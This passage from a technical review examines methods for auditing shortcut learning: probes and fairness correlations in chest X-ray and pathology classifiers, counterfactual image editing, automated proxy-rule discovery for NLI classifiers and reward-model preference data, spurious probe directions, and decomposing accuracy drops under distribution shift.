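| Balanced | about zero | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The negative correlations indicate shortcut learning, because a larger probe error means that a network encodes age less, and the networks that encoded age less were fairer. In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on X-rays from another American collection, CheXpert. They measured the encoding of race by the AUC of a probe that predicted whether patients had reported being Black or White. A higher AUC means more encoding, so the positive correlation of 0.469 between encoding and unfairness also indicates a shortcut.

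The pattern across the three effusion datasets is the best evidence that the method works. The correlation is strong where the researchers strengthened the association between age and effusion, weak in the original data, and not significant where they removed the association. They found similar results for two other X-ray labels when they biased the data.

The result for the original data is less convincing by itself. With a rank correlation of −0.224, age encoding accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the fairness ranking, compared with 45 percent in the biased data. Reducing age encoding also lowered performance somewhat. Some of the lost features may have been useful signs of disease that happen to vary with age, so part of the gain in fairness could come from making the classifier weaker overall. In the cardiomegaly experiment, however, some networks were fairer than the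 ordinary classifier and performed just as well.

### Why equal encoding can go with unequal reliance

Brown and colleagues also compared networks that encoded age equally well but came from different training data. They selected those with a probe error between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The 24 networks trained on balanced data averaged a separation of 0.0016, or a difference of about 1.6 percent per decade. The 43 networks trained on biased data averaged 0.0384, or 47 percent per decade. The two ranges did not overlap. An auditor who ran only the age probe would have reached the same result for both sets of networks.

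The training data may explain this result. In the balanced data, age hardly helps to predict effusion, so using it would barely improve the effusion head's predictions, even when the age head makes the shared layers encode it. In the biased data, using age improves those predictions.

Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger performance gaps between patient groups in models that encoded demographics more strongly. That finding is compatible with their own. Within the biased dataset, networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair, but this relation does not hold across datasets in which age is associated with disease to different degrees.

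The acne classifier described earlier is another case where a model encoded age and was unfair without a clear link between the two, although the age gap between patients with and without acne was larger than the gap in the biased effusion data. Brown and colleagues suggest that the unfairness may instead arise because acne looks different in older patients, or because the labels or images are of poorer quality for some ages. The experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right. Erasing age from the classifier's features probably wouldn't address the cause of the unfairness.

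Shortcut testing requires a record of the attribute for every patient and, in this design, 125 training runs. Changing the scaling factor must also produce a wide range of encoding. In simulations with handwritten digits, the random seed alone sometimes changed the encoding greatly, which makes the correlation unreliable. Small patient groups can make the fairness measure too noisy to use. The p-values are calculated as if the networks were independent observations, but all of them share the same training and test films, so a significant result may not hold for another sample of patients.

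The test also evaluates a training recipe rather than a single deployed classifier. A hospital's frozen classifier is at best one of the five networks with a scaling factor of zero, and the other 120 were trained only for the experiment. Brown and colleagues add that the method detects shortcut learning but does not measure its strength.

### Combining several detectors of encoding

Cajas and colleagues used ShortKit-ML to test whether many detectors are a better guide than one probe. Its detectors test for information about an attribute in a model's embeddings. The researchers first generated embeddings from random numbers and shifted a few dimensions between two groups, so they knew where the signal was. Twelve detectors could run on these data.

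Three of the twelve detectors raised an alarm every time, even when the groups did not differ, and four never did, however large the difference. At a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, five detectors raised an alarm, and from 0.8 upwards eight did. Requiring at least seven alarms gave no false positives but missed the 0.2 difference every time. Because three detectors always raise an alarm and four never do, this rule in effect requires alarms from four of the remaining five.

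Results on real X-rays were similar. Cajas and colleagues examined seven pretrained image encoders on CheXpert films and four on films from MIMIC-CXR, another American collection. In every case, detectors raised alarms for sex, age and race. Between five and eight of the thirteen detectors responded, or two to five of ten after excluding the three that always do. Two more detectors gave false alarms every time on artificial embeddings with many dimensions, one at 256 dimensions and above and the other at 512. Theiltter second of these also responded to age and race with the RAD-DINO encoder on MIMIC-CXR films. RAD-DINO's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so that detector's alarms are weak evidence here. Excluding it and the three that always respond leaves only one detector, which uses clustering.

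Linear probes found sex in most encoders but never found race, while the clustering detector found both. Cajas and colleagues conclude that the encoders represent race nonlinearly. They may be right, in which case an audit with linear probes can miss an attribute. But the clustering detector may instead be responding to clusters caused by disease or equipment, which real embeddings contain and the researchers' random data did not. The alarms for age and race were identical in every encoder, which the researchers attribute to the yes-or-no thresholds. An auditor should therefore look at the underlying scores as well as the number of alarms.

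The detectors agreed more on photographs of celebrities, where ten of thirteen found known associations between gender and blond hair, make-up or attractiveness. The paper is inconsistent about which detectors found them. According to one passage, three detectors that use training behaviour did, but the results table shows that only one of those three did.

None of these counts measures reliance, and Cajas and colleagues themselves describe an alarm as a reason for further investigation.

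### Withholding one class from one medical centre

A more direct experiment gives a network the chance to learn a false association and checks whether it does. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) used microscope slides of two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). The slides in this collection came from many medical centres with different staining and scanning methods.

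The researchers train a network twice, once without any slides from a chosen centre and once with that centre's slides of one cancer but not the other. Both versions then classify the same test slides from the centre. The added slides should not make the network worse at identifying the withheld cancer if it has learned the appearance of the cancers, but a network that has learned to recognise the centre would tend to assign all the centre's slides to the cancer it saw there.

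In one run with a centre called Asterand, the first network misclassified 48 of 256 adenocarcinoma samples. After the researchers added only squamous cell slides from Asterand, the number rose to 198. Errors on squamous cell samples fell from 149 of 257 to 2. They combine the two changes in error rate into a score:

S = (change for the withheld cancer) − (change for the added cancer) = 0.58 − (−0.57) = 1.15.

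The score can range from −2 to 2, and they interpret zero as no sign of a shortcut.

Kheiri and colleagues repeated the experiment with three network architectures, several combinations of centres and five random seeds. All 30 average scores were positive. For Johns Hopkins, with four centres, one architecture's error rate on the withheld cancer rose from 14 to 71 percent, and its score was 1.00. The other two architectures scored 0.65 and 0.88. The effect remained when they used five centres instead of three or four.

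Some of the reported figures need correcting. The highest average score, 1.15 for a ResNet at Asterand, doesn't match the error rates printed beside it, which give 0.37. The other scores match their error rates to within rounding. The worked example and the averages also differ on which cancer shows the larger effect at Asterand, so one of them probably has the labels swapped.

The score S also overstates how much the experiment can attribute to the centre. Adding slides of only one cancer makes that cancer more common in the training data, which alone can push a network towards predicting it. The network may also get better at recognising that cancer under the centre's staining, which is legitimate learning but still raises S. A useful control would add the same number of slides of that cancer from a different centre. If errors on the withheld cancer rose much less than in the original experiment,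 the centre's appearance would be the more likely cause.

Even without that control, error rates of around 70 percent are hard to explain by a modest change in class balance. They suggest that models trained with these recipes readily learn to link a centre to a cancer when the data permit it. Like shortcut testing, the experiment provides little evidence about a particular frozen classifier, and it requires a record of where each slide came from.

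### Changing the attribute in the image

To test a frozen classifier, an auditor has to change the image. An auditor can easily swap a hospital token, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but age, sex and the angle of the X-ray affect the whole film. Researchers have therefore begun to use image generators to produce counterfactual images, which are versions of the same patient's film with one attribute changed.

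*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of this kind, RadCF. It infers from the film everything that the recorded attributes don't explain, such as the patient's individual anatomy, and stores it as a noise vector. It then changes one attribute, for example the view from front-to-back to back-to-front, and generates a new film from the same noise vector and the new attribute.

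In an audit, the edit must change the attribute and nothing else that matters. When RadCF changed the view, a separate classifier recognised the new view in 99.6 percent of the films. A second classifier gave the correct effusion label for only 72.6 percent, compared with 76.2 percent of films edited by the best competing generator. Some of these errors are the second classifier's own, so this figure does not measure how often the edit altered the effusion. But if the edit altered the effusion in some films, a classifier that used only effusion would change its output and appear to rely on the view.

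The generator also loses some fine detail when it processes any film. An auditor should therefore compare the edited film with a regenerated version that has the original attribute, rather than with the original film. This control serves the same purpose as the random patches in the token experiment. Xing and colleagues report that their images can be used to detect shortcut learning in a classifier and to help reduce it. *RoentMod* (2025), which presented another chest X-ray editor a year earlier, criticises previous text-guided editors for inventing details and points out that radiologists had not evaluated those editors' images.

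*AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual images in a statistical test. The image generator is designed to first remove information about self-reported race from its representation of an image. It then produces versions of the image with the race label set to Asian, Black or White. A paired t-test checks whether the classifier's predictions depend on that label.

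Ma and colleagues first applied the test to 1,000 classifiers trained on artificial data, where they could calculate the true effect of changing the attribute. They counted a classifier as biased if the change affected its expected prediction in more than 20 percent of cases. The test flagged 96.1 percent of the biased classifiers and 22.0 percent of the others. Some of the others did rely on the attribute in a minority of cases, so not all of those flags were wrong. But if only one classifier in ten were biased, about two-thirds of the flagged classifiers would be ones that Ma and colleagues count as close to unbiased.

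The results on real X-rays look better but are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues tested 100 classifiers on CheXpert and 100 on MIMIC-CXR. The test flagged about 96 percent of the biased classifiers and 15 percent of the least biased ones. But nobody knows the true effect of race on these classifiers' predictions, so the researchers estimated it with their own generator's representation. The figures therefore measure agreement between two calculations that use the same generator, and an error in the generator could affect both.

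They also checked the images directly. A network trained to recognise race identified the intended group in 89 to 94 percent of them. Another network could barely distinguish real films from regenerated ones when race stayed the same (AUC 0.51 to 0.52), and did only modestly better when race had changed.

These checks do not rule out that the edit also changes how much disease the film shows. If a disease is more common in one racial group in the training data, information about the disease is also information about race. A representation that contains nothing about race must then lose some information about the disease, and the generator may restore it according to the race label. If this changes the amount of disease shown, even a classifier that relied only on disease would fail the test. An auditor could check for this by asking radiologists to grade the disease in both versions without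 telling them which was edited.

Ma and colleagues argue against judging bias by comparing prediction rates or error rates between groups, because an accurate classifier can fail such a comparison when disease rates differ between the groups. In their experiments, such comparisons often missed biased classifiers. Separation, the measure used in shortcut testing, also compares error rates. Brown and colleagues avoid part of the objection by testing whether separation changes with encoding, rather than treating any non-zero value as evidence of a shortcut.

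Counterfactual images can also help forecast how a classifier will perform after a change of equipment or population. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) changed the apparent scanner or the patient's recorded sex in chest X-rays and mammograms. The resulting performance drops matched real drops on new data better than the drops caused by simple edits such as rotation or contrast adjustment. One likely reason is that developers often train classifiers on images edited in these ways, so testing with the same edits can make a classifier look more robust than it is. However, to simulate a particular scanner, the generator must have been trained on images from it, and a hospital that has just bought a new machine may have none.

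## Experiments on text classifiers, reward models and probes

Suspected proxies are easier to control in text than in images. An image generator that changes one attribute of a chest X-ray may also change others that nobody can fully list. If the suspected proxy in a text is a word or the length of a sentence, an auditor can define it with a rule that a computer checks, edit the text until the rule no longer applies, and read exactly what changed.

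In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this process, from finding proxies to retraining the classifier without them. Their main task is natural language inference, in which the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. Both models are old and small by current standards, but earlier research had established which proxies they use on this task, which provides a check on the results.

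### From proposed rules to tested associations

UNMASK starts with 5,000 MNLI pairs. The language model GPT-4o receives them in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. One rule returns true when the hypothesis contains a word such as "not", "never" or "nothing". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code does what its description says, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it doesn't. Removing faulty and duplicate rules leaves 172 of the 625 proposals.

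Ravuru and Srivastava next test every rule for an association with each of the three labels. Some of these 516 tests would succeed by chance, so they use a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. They run the tests on 70 percent of the pairs and repeat the successful ones on the other 30 percent. They then keep the ten best rules that pass both times.

The negation rule has an odds ratio of 2.86. About 53 percent of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with about 28 percent of the other pairs. The code matches only lowercase whole words, so it misses "No" at the start of a hypothesis, and the true association may be slightly different.

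Repeating a test on held-out cases reduces false findings but also rejects some real ones. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measured both effects in a related audit, which searches for kinds of input on which a language model makes more errors. The researchers first shuffled the errors so that any pattern would be false. With one choice of settings on LongBench v2, a long-document test, the audit still found at least one pattern in 22.6 percent of runs but confirmed one on held-out cases in only 8.4 percent. When they planted a real pattern, the LongBench audit confirmed it in about 80 percent of simulations only if the error rates inside and outside the pattern differed by 46 to 47 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava have thousands of pairs for their association tests, which should therefore miss less, but their later tests use far fewer.

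### Comparing errors, then editing the text

The associations so far are facts about MNLI and would be the same for any classifier. To look for reliance, UNMASK first uses pairs in which the proxy points to the wrong label, like the conflicting films in the X-ray example. For example, it checks whether the classifier predicts "contradiction" more often for entailed pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis than when the rule does not apply. All ten rules passed this check on both BERT and RoBERTa.

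A higher error rate on conflicting cases can have other causes, as the X-ray example showed, so the final test edits the text. GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the rule no longer applies, which the rule's code confirms, but the correct label stays the same. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without seeing the intended label, and the edit counts only if Qwen3-32B's label matches the intended one.

Suppose the premise is "The committee approved the plan" and the hypothesis is "The committee did not approve the plan". Changing the hypothesis to "The committee rejected the plan" removes the negation word and leaves a contradiction. The effect is

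Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where the label is the one that goes with the proxy, here "contradiction". If the classifier's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85, Δp is −0.10, or −10 points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a rule as confirmed if the average Δp is below −3 points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. Nine of the ten rules met this standard on BERT and six did on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. The table shows five of the ten.

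| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average effect on BERT | Confirmed on BERT | Confirmed on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
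| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same pairs, so both were exposed to the dataset association behind the fourth rule. BERT relied on it, but RoBERTa apparently did not, since its average shift on 78 edited pairs was almost exactly zero. An audit of the training data alone would not have revealed this difference, so an auditor has to test each model.

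However, the counts of nine and six exaggerate the difference between BERT and RoBERTa. Six of the ten rules are variations on negative or absolute words, three are versions of word overlap, and one concerns length. RoBERTa relied on rules of all three kinds. Three rules were confirmed on BERT but not on RoBERTa, and the two of these missing from the table are also less clear cases, with p-values of 0.10 and 0.17 for RoBERTa in one reported run. Directly comparing how much each edit changed the two models' outputs would be a better test than comparing whether each rule was confirmed.

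The last rule in the table has the strongest association, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance. But only 27 distinct pairs remained after editing, and by their own calculation the test had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. That effect is also as large as some that passed the test, so the result leaves the question of reliance open.

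They also ran the test on sentiment classifiers, where they expected no spurious reliance. Words such as "terrible" are associated with negative film reviews because they express the reviewer's opinion. In the IMDB reviews, eight rules based on such words passed the error comparison, but the edits confirmed none of them, and the average effect was 0.67 points. In SST-2, which contains short sentences from reviews, the edits confirmed none of five rules.

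This is good evidence that comparing errors produces too many false alarms. A favourable review that contains "terrible" may well include real complaints, so a classifier that understood the whole review would also find it harder than most. The result is weaker evidence that BERT ignores words like "terrible". IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, and an edit that keeps the sentiment leaves many other words expressing it. The experiment also used only one training run of one model.

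### Does the edit change only the proxy?

A human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 for natural language inference. The other five inference edits mostly softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If 10 percent of edits changed the correct label, a perfect classifier that ignored the proxy could still show an average Δp as low as −10 points. Softened meanings should cause a smaller drop, but the confirmed effects are only about −7 to −15 points.

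Ravuru and Srivastava used the same edits for both models, so RoBERTa's results help check whether the edits changed the text's meaning. If the edits for the fourth rule in the table had often done so, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too.

An edit can also make a pair harder to classify. For the word-overlap rule, an entailed hypothesis may share at most two words with its premise. If the premise is "The museum closed its doors in 1998 after a fire", the hypothesis "The museum closed in 1998" might be replaced with "That building stopped admitting visitors before 2000". The new hypothesis still follows from the premise, but classifying it correctly requires recognising several paraphrases and comparing two dates. Even a classifier that doesn't rely on shared words could lose confidence, so the drop of 15 points probably reflects both reliance on shared words and added difficulty.

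Pairs in which word overlap suggests the wrong label could separate the two explanations. One example is a contradiction whose sentences share many words. If the classifier relies on overlap, removing the overlap should lower the probability of "entailment". If the edit only makes the pair harder, the classifier should become less sure of "contradiction", and the probability of "entailment" should stay the same or rise.

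When several proxies occur in one text, UNMASK removes them together by default, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe Δp as an upper bound on each proxy's contribution. They tested BERT on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. All ten rules were confirmed when proxies were removed together, but one of them, a rule for interjections, failed a stricter test that removed one proxy and kept the others (p = 0.068).

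The ten CivilComments rules also show that a classifier can rely on a feature that isn't spurious. Removing the proxies lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points, with the largest drop from removing derogatory words such as "idiot". An insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so a good classifier should probably rely on it. Mentions of race or religion, whose removal caused drops of 43 to 52 points, are much better candidates for spurious proxies. Δp does not distinguish spurious features from relevant ones. The pipeline depends on GPT-4o to propose only patterns that are irrelevant to the task, but GPT-4o seems to have proposed a relevant one here.

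### Retraining with the rules as groups

Retraining with groups defined by the same rules is another way to check whether the rules matter. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the retrained inference models on HANS, a set of pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but often doesn't follow from it. The ordinary BERT classifier scored 52.4 percent. It labelled almost every pair an entailment, so it was right on nearly all the entailed pairs but on only 1 to 10 percent of the others, depending on their grammatical form.

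The best retraining method raised the score by 12.58 points, to 65.0 percent. It trains the classifier alongside a small model whose only input is whether each rule applies, so the classifier gains less from learning what the rules already predict. It also weights the pairs to balance each rule across the labels, much like the group weights w(a,y). Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points. The weights contributed little, since the method reached 63.8 percent without them and scores varied by about 4 points between training runs. RoBERTa started at 74.5 percent and gained 4.1 points.

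On CivilComments, the researchers used Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups. They measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of the toxic or non-toxic label with eight demographic identities:

| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 59.0% |
| BERT, last layer retrained on groups from the rules | 71.8% |
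| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa, last layer retrained on groups from the rules | 72.1% |

Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1 percent with BERT and hand-labelled groups. The rules needed no demographic labels, but they covered only six of the eight identities, leaving out "male" and "female". RoBERTa did better than BERT on HANS but had lower worst-group accuracy here before retraining, so a model that relies less on one kind of proxy may rely more on another.

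Most of the benefit came from finding good groups. With BERT, dropping the interjection rule because it had failed the stricter edit test raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. Groups based on single words that statistically predict toxicity gave 64.8 percent, or 68.2 percent after the same association tests. The advantage of the rules over single words also depended on the retraining method. When the researchers trained with the small rule-based model instead, groups from the rules gave 66.0 percent and groups from single words gave 69.3 percent.

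Retraining can shrink edit effects without improving the classifier. Retraining BERT's last layer for natural language inference reduced the average size of Δp by 62 percent, but MNLI accuracy fell by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness. Δp also shrinks when a classifier becomes less confident about everything, so an auditor who uses it to check a repair should also measure accuracy on conflicting cases.

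### Rules found in preference data

Developers train reward models to score a chatbot's responses as people would, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. If a reward model relies on a proxy such as length or an apologetic tone, the chatbot may learn to produce responses with that feature. Each example in the preference data consists of a prompt, a response people chose and one they rejected, so the search for rules works much as before.

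Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery and association steps to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In its section on staying focused on the question, responses of more than 300 words were more often the rejected ones, with an odds ratio of 6.39. In the mathematics section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with chosen responses, with an odds ratio of 22.7. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed.

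They describe these findings as known biases of reward models, but they didn't test a reward model at this stage, so the results only concern the benchmark. Some of the associations are also legitimate. The strongest, with an odds ratio of 161, links chosen responses to refusing requests for personal information, which is often right. To test whether a reward model relies on apologies, an auditor could remove only the apology from a correct refusal and compare the model's scores for the two versions.

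### Planting a token to test the audit

An auditor can test an audit by planting a proxy and checking whether the audit finds it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, while studying how well models predict human preferences, such as which jokes get upvotes and which papers win prizes. They wanted to know how much of a trained model's accuracy can't be explained by criteria that people can put into words. If the model used spurious features, they would overestimate that share.

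They added a footnote mark to 55 percent of the popular jokes and 15 percent of the unpopular ones. The mark alone then predicts popularity with an AUC of

0.5 + (0.55 − 0.15)/2 = 0.70.

They also wrote two scoring criteria that respond to the mark. One referred to it openly, and the other disguised it as a matter of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". A language model scored the altered jokes on these and on two real quality criteria. The researchers then stratified the jokes by whether they had the mark and compared them only within each group. Since the mark is constant within a group, a criterion that measures only the mark should lose all its predictive power.

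| Criterion | AUC, all jokes | AUC within strata |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mark, disguised | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Planted mark, named openly | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| The joke has a reveal that a reader can locate | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| The point survives as a quotable line | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The statistical tests raised no false alarms on 112 criteria that the researchers regarded as genuine. If those criteria were independent, this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. In another test, the researchers resampled the jokes so that popular ones came from later years. The AUC for year fell from 0.75 to 0.53 when they compared jokes from the same era. The tests flagged none of 180 other criteria.

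The tests were much worse at finding spurious criteria that nobody had planted. Of 68 criteria already classed as spurious, the statistics flagged only six. Classing the other 62 as spurious depended on a language model's judgement of whether each criterion measured the quality of the work or the circumstances in which it was collected. A planted mark is easy to find because the auditor knows exactly which variable to stratify on. Even so, the test that scrambles the words and checks whether a criterion still predicts popularity missed it, because the criteria referred to a mark at the end of the joke and scrambling moved it elsewhere.

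Stratification shows why a criterion predicts popularity, but not whether a trained model relies on the mark. To test their models for this, Spangher and colleagues subtracted the part of each score that a linear regression could predict from the suspected spurious variables. With 58 such variables, the joke model's AUC fell from 0.747 to 0.641, while the same procedure with shuffled variables lowered it by only 0.004. The larger drop is too big to be noise, but it may overstate the model's reliance on these variables. If longer stories also tend to be better, for example, subtracting what length predicts also removes some of what quality contributes to the score.

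Accidental proxies can be as simple as deliberately planted ones. In data from the *New Yorker* caption contest, the finalists had curly quotation marks and the other entries had straight ones or none. A classifier using caption embeddings separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.730 after the researchers standardised quotation marks and dashes, which suggests that the classifier had relied mostly on the magazine's typesetting. They later found that final full stops also distinguished finalists, because editors had tidied the punctuation.

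### Accurate probes that miss the concept

Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Earlier sections used them to find out what the model encodes, but developers can also deploy them, for example to flag harmful requests to a language model or deceptive answers from it. Like any other classifier, a probe can learn a proxy from its training data in either role.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be without ever seeing the concept it is supposed to detect. They used ResNet50, an image network, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, for example, the procedure is as follows:

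1. Train an ordinary probe on the network's activations for 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a new probe to separate those 50 mistakes from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 new pictures with horses and 100 without.

The ordinary probes averaged 81 percent accuracy. The new probes averaged 74 percent, although their training data contained no examples of the target object. Guessing would give 50 percent. The ordinary and new probes for the same object pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Ordinary probes for a sink and a toilet, which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

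Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Their experiment shows that accuracy on ordinary test pictures can't establish what a probe detects. But some of the mistakes may have been pictures of cows, which share horses' body shape as well as their grassy background. A probe trained on those mistakes could use real features of horses, so the 74 percent may not all come from context.

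One reason for the problem is that there were far fewer training pictures than activation dimensions. A linear probe could separate the training pictures perfectly for all 148 objects. Many different directions will do this, and the training data don't show which one represents the object. Probes on language models are also often trained on fewer examples than there are dimensions, though this experiment didn't include any.

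The problem also affects audits of what a network encodes. A probe that recovers a patient's age from a network's activations may be detecting a disease common in old people, in which case the network need not encode age separately.

### Which of two correlated features a probe learns

A simple calculation shows which feature a probe will follow when two always occur together. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect harmful requests. All the harmful examples come from testers who type informally, and all the harmless ones come from formal office messages. Let a be the average change in the activations when a request is harmful instead of harmless, and b the change when it is informal instead of formal. If the two changes simply add up, the average activations are

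harmful and informal: m + (a + b)/2

harmless and formal: m − (a + b)/2,

where m is the midpoint. The simplest linear probe points from one average to the other, in the direction a + b, and labels a request "harmful" if it lies on the harmful side of m. A harmful request in formal language has average activations of m + (a − b)/2, so its score is

(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2.

The score is positive only if |a| is larger than |b|. We can therefore think of half the squared length of each vector as the feature's strength, and the probe follows the stronger feature. If |a| = 1, |b| = 2 and the vectors are perpendicular, the training classes have average scores of 2.5 and −2.5, and the probe may be perfectly accurate on test data from the same sources. But formal harmful requests average −1.5, so most would pass as harmless, and informal harmless requests average 1.5, so most would trigger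 an alarm.

Adding conflicting examples changes the probe's direction. If a share c of the examples in each class have the "wrong" style, the probe points along a + (1 − 2c)b. With the lengths above, formal harmful requests get a positive average score only if c exceeds 37.5 percent. Giving the conflicting examples more weight has the same effect as collecting more of them, and weights that make style independent of harm remove b from the direction. Reweighting cannot do this if the data contain no conflicting examples. Probes fitted by logistic regression can work with fewer conflicting examples, because the fit depends on individual errors and on how the activations vary within each class.

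The calculation doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which changes the activations, so a fine-tuned classifier and a probe trained on the same examples may rely on different features. An auditor should test both models on formal harmful requests and informal harmless ones, and report the error rate for each kind of request. Rewriting each request in the other style without changing its meaning would show how much style alone changes the score.

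## Evidence from real shifts and systems in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the shift and knew what had changed. When a real system is used in a new place or a later year, the auditor may see only that accuracy has fallen. Reweighting the old data to match the new inputs can reproduce this drop only if P(Y|X) is unchanged, so the method's practical value depends on how often that holds in real shifts.

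### How often P(Y|X) changes

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies real shifts with a benchmark called WhyShift. The benchmark has five tables of data, three from the American census, one on road accidents and one on taxi trips. Models are trained on data from one place, such as California, and tested on data from another, such as Puerto Rico. The 2023 version of the paper covers 22 methods and more than 86,000 model configurations, while a later version, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reports 60,000 configurations.

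Liu and colleagues' analysis includes 169 pairs of training and test data where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2 percent of these pairs, they attribute more than half of the drop to conditional shift, though their introduction gives the share as 80 percent. The table shows seven examples. Its last column, R², measures how well a model's accuracy on the original data predicts its accuracy on the new data, across all methods and settings.

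| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
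| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift by changing the mix of ages, because they found few natural examples of covariate shift. Accuracy on the original data predicts accuracy on the new data well in the last two rows and poorly in the others. An auditor therefore can't assume that the model that does best on the original data will also do best on new data.

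Liu and colleagues suggest that missing features cause most of the conditional shifts. Two people with the same education and occupation may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because of local economic conditions that aren't in the table.

The figure of 87.2 percent covers only shifts that caused large drops in performance, and most of these are between places. In the one natural shift over time in the table, changes in the inputs mattered more. Liu and colleagues also looked at five older comparisons between demographic groups, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women. Models trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as models trained on the smallest group, which suggests that P(Y|X) was similar in both.

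Conditional shift may also be rarer in images. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which examines 7,650 shifts between places in census data, argues that people label pictures consistently because the picture contains what they need to know. This is plausible for bird photographs but less convincing for chest X-rays, whose labels can depend on blood tests and each hospital's labelling habits.

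None of the methods designed for robustness reliably outperformed ordinary ones in WhyShift. Methods for imbalanced data and fairness did about as well as XGBoost, the standard tree-based method they were built on. The results of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case within a range of distributions, varied greatly with its settings. The ranking of methods changed from one shift to the next. A small set of labelled cases from the new place helped considerably.

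This complicates audits that retrain a model. If a reweighted model does no better than the original in a new place, the original may not have relied on the proxy, or the shift may involve an unrecorded feature that the weights could not correct for.

### Dividing a drop in accuracy into three parts

The shares in the table come from DISDE, a method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* to explain why a model's performance falls. Let R_P(x) be the classifier's error rate on training-distribution cases with input x, and R_Q(x) its error rate on deployment cases with the same input. A fixed classifier gives the same output for the same input, so these two rates can differ only if P(Y|X) has changed.

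The comparison makes sense only for inputs that occur in both distributions. DISDE therefore defines a shared distribution S, with density

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where p and q are the input densities in training and deployment. S gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. The total increase in error is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]. This term is large if the inputs that the two distributions share were already difficult for the classifier in training.
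2. E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)]. This term holds the inputs fixed and measures the effect of the change in P(Y|X).
3. E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)]. This term is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that are common in deployment but rare or absent in training.

To estimate the terms, the auditor trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. With equal numbers of each, the auditor weights every case by the estimated probability that it came from the other set. These weights can't exceed 1, whereas the ordinary importance weight q(x)/p(x) can be extremely large.

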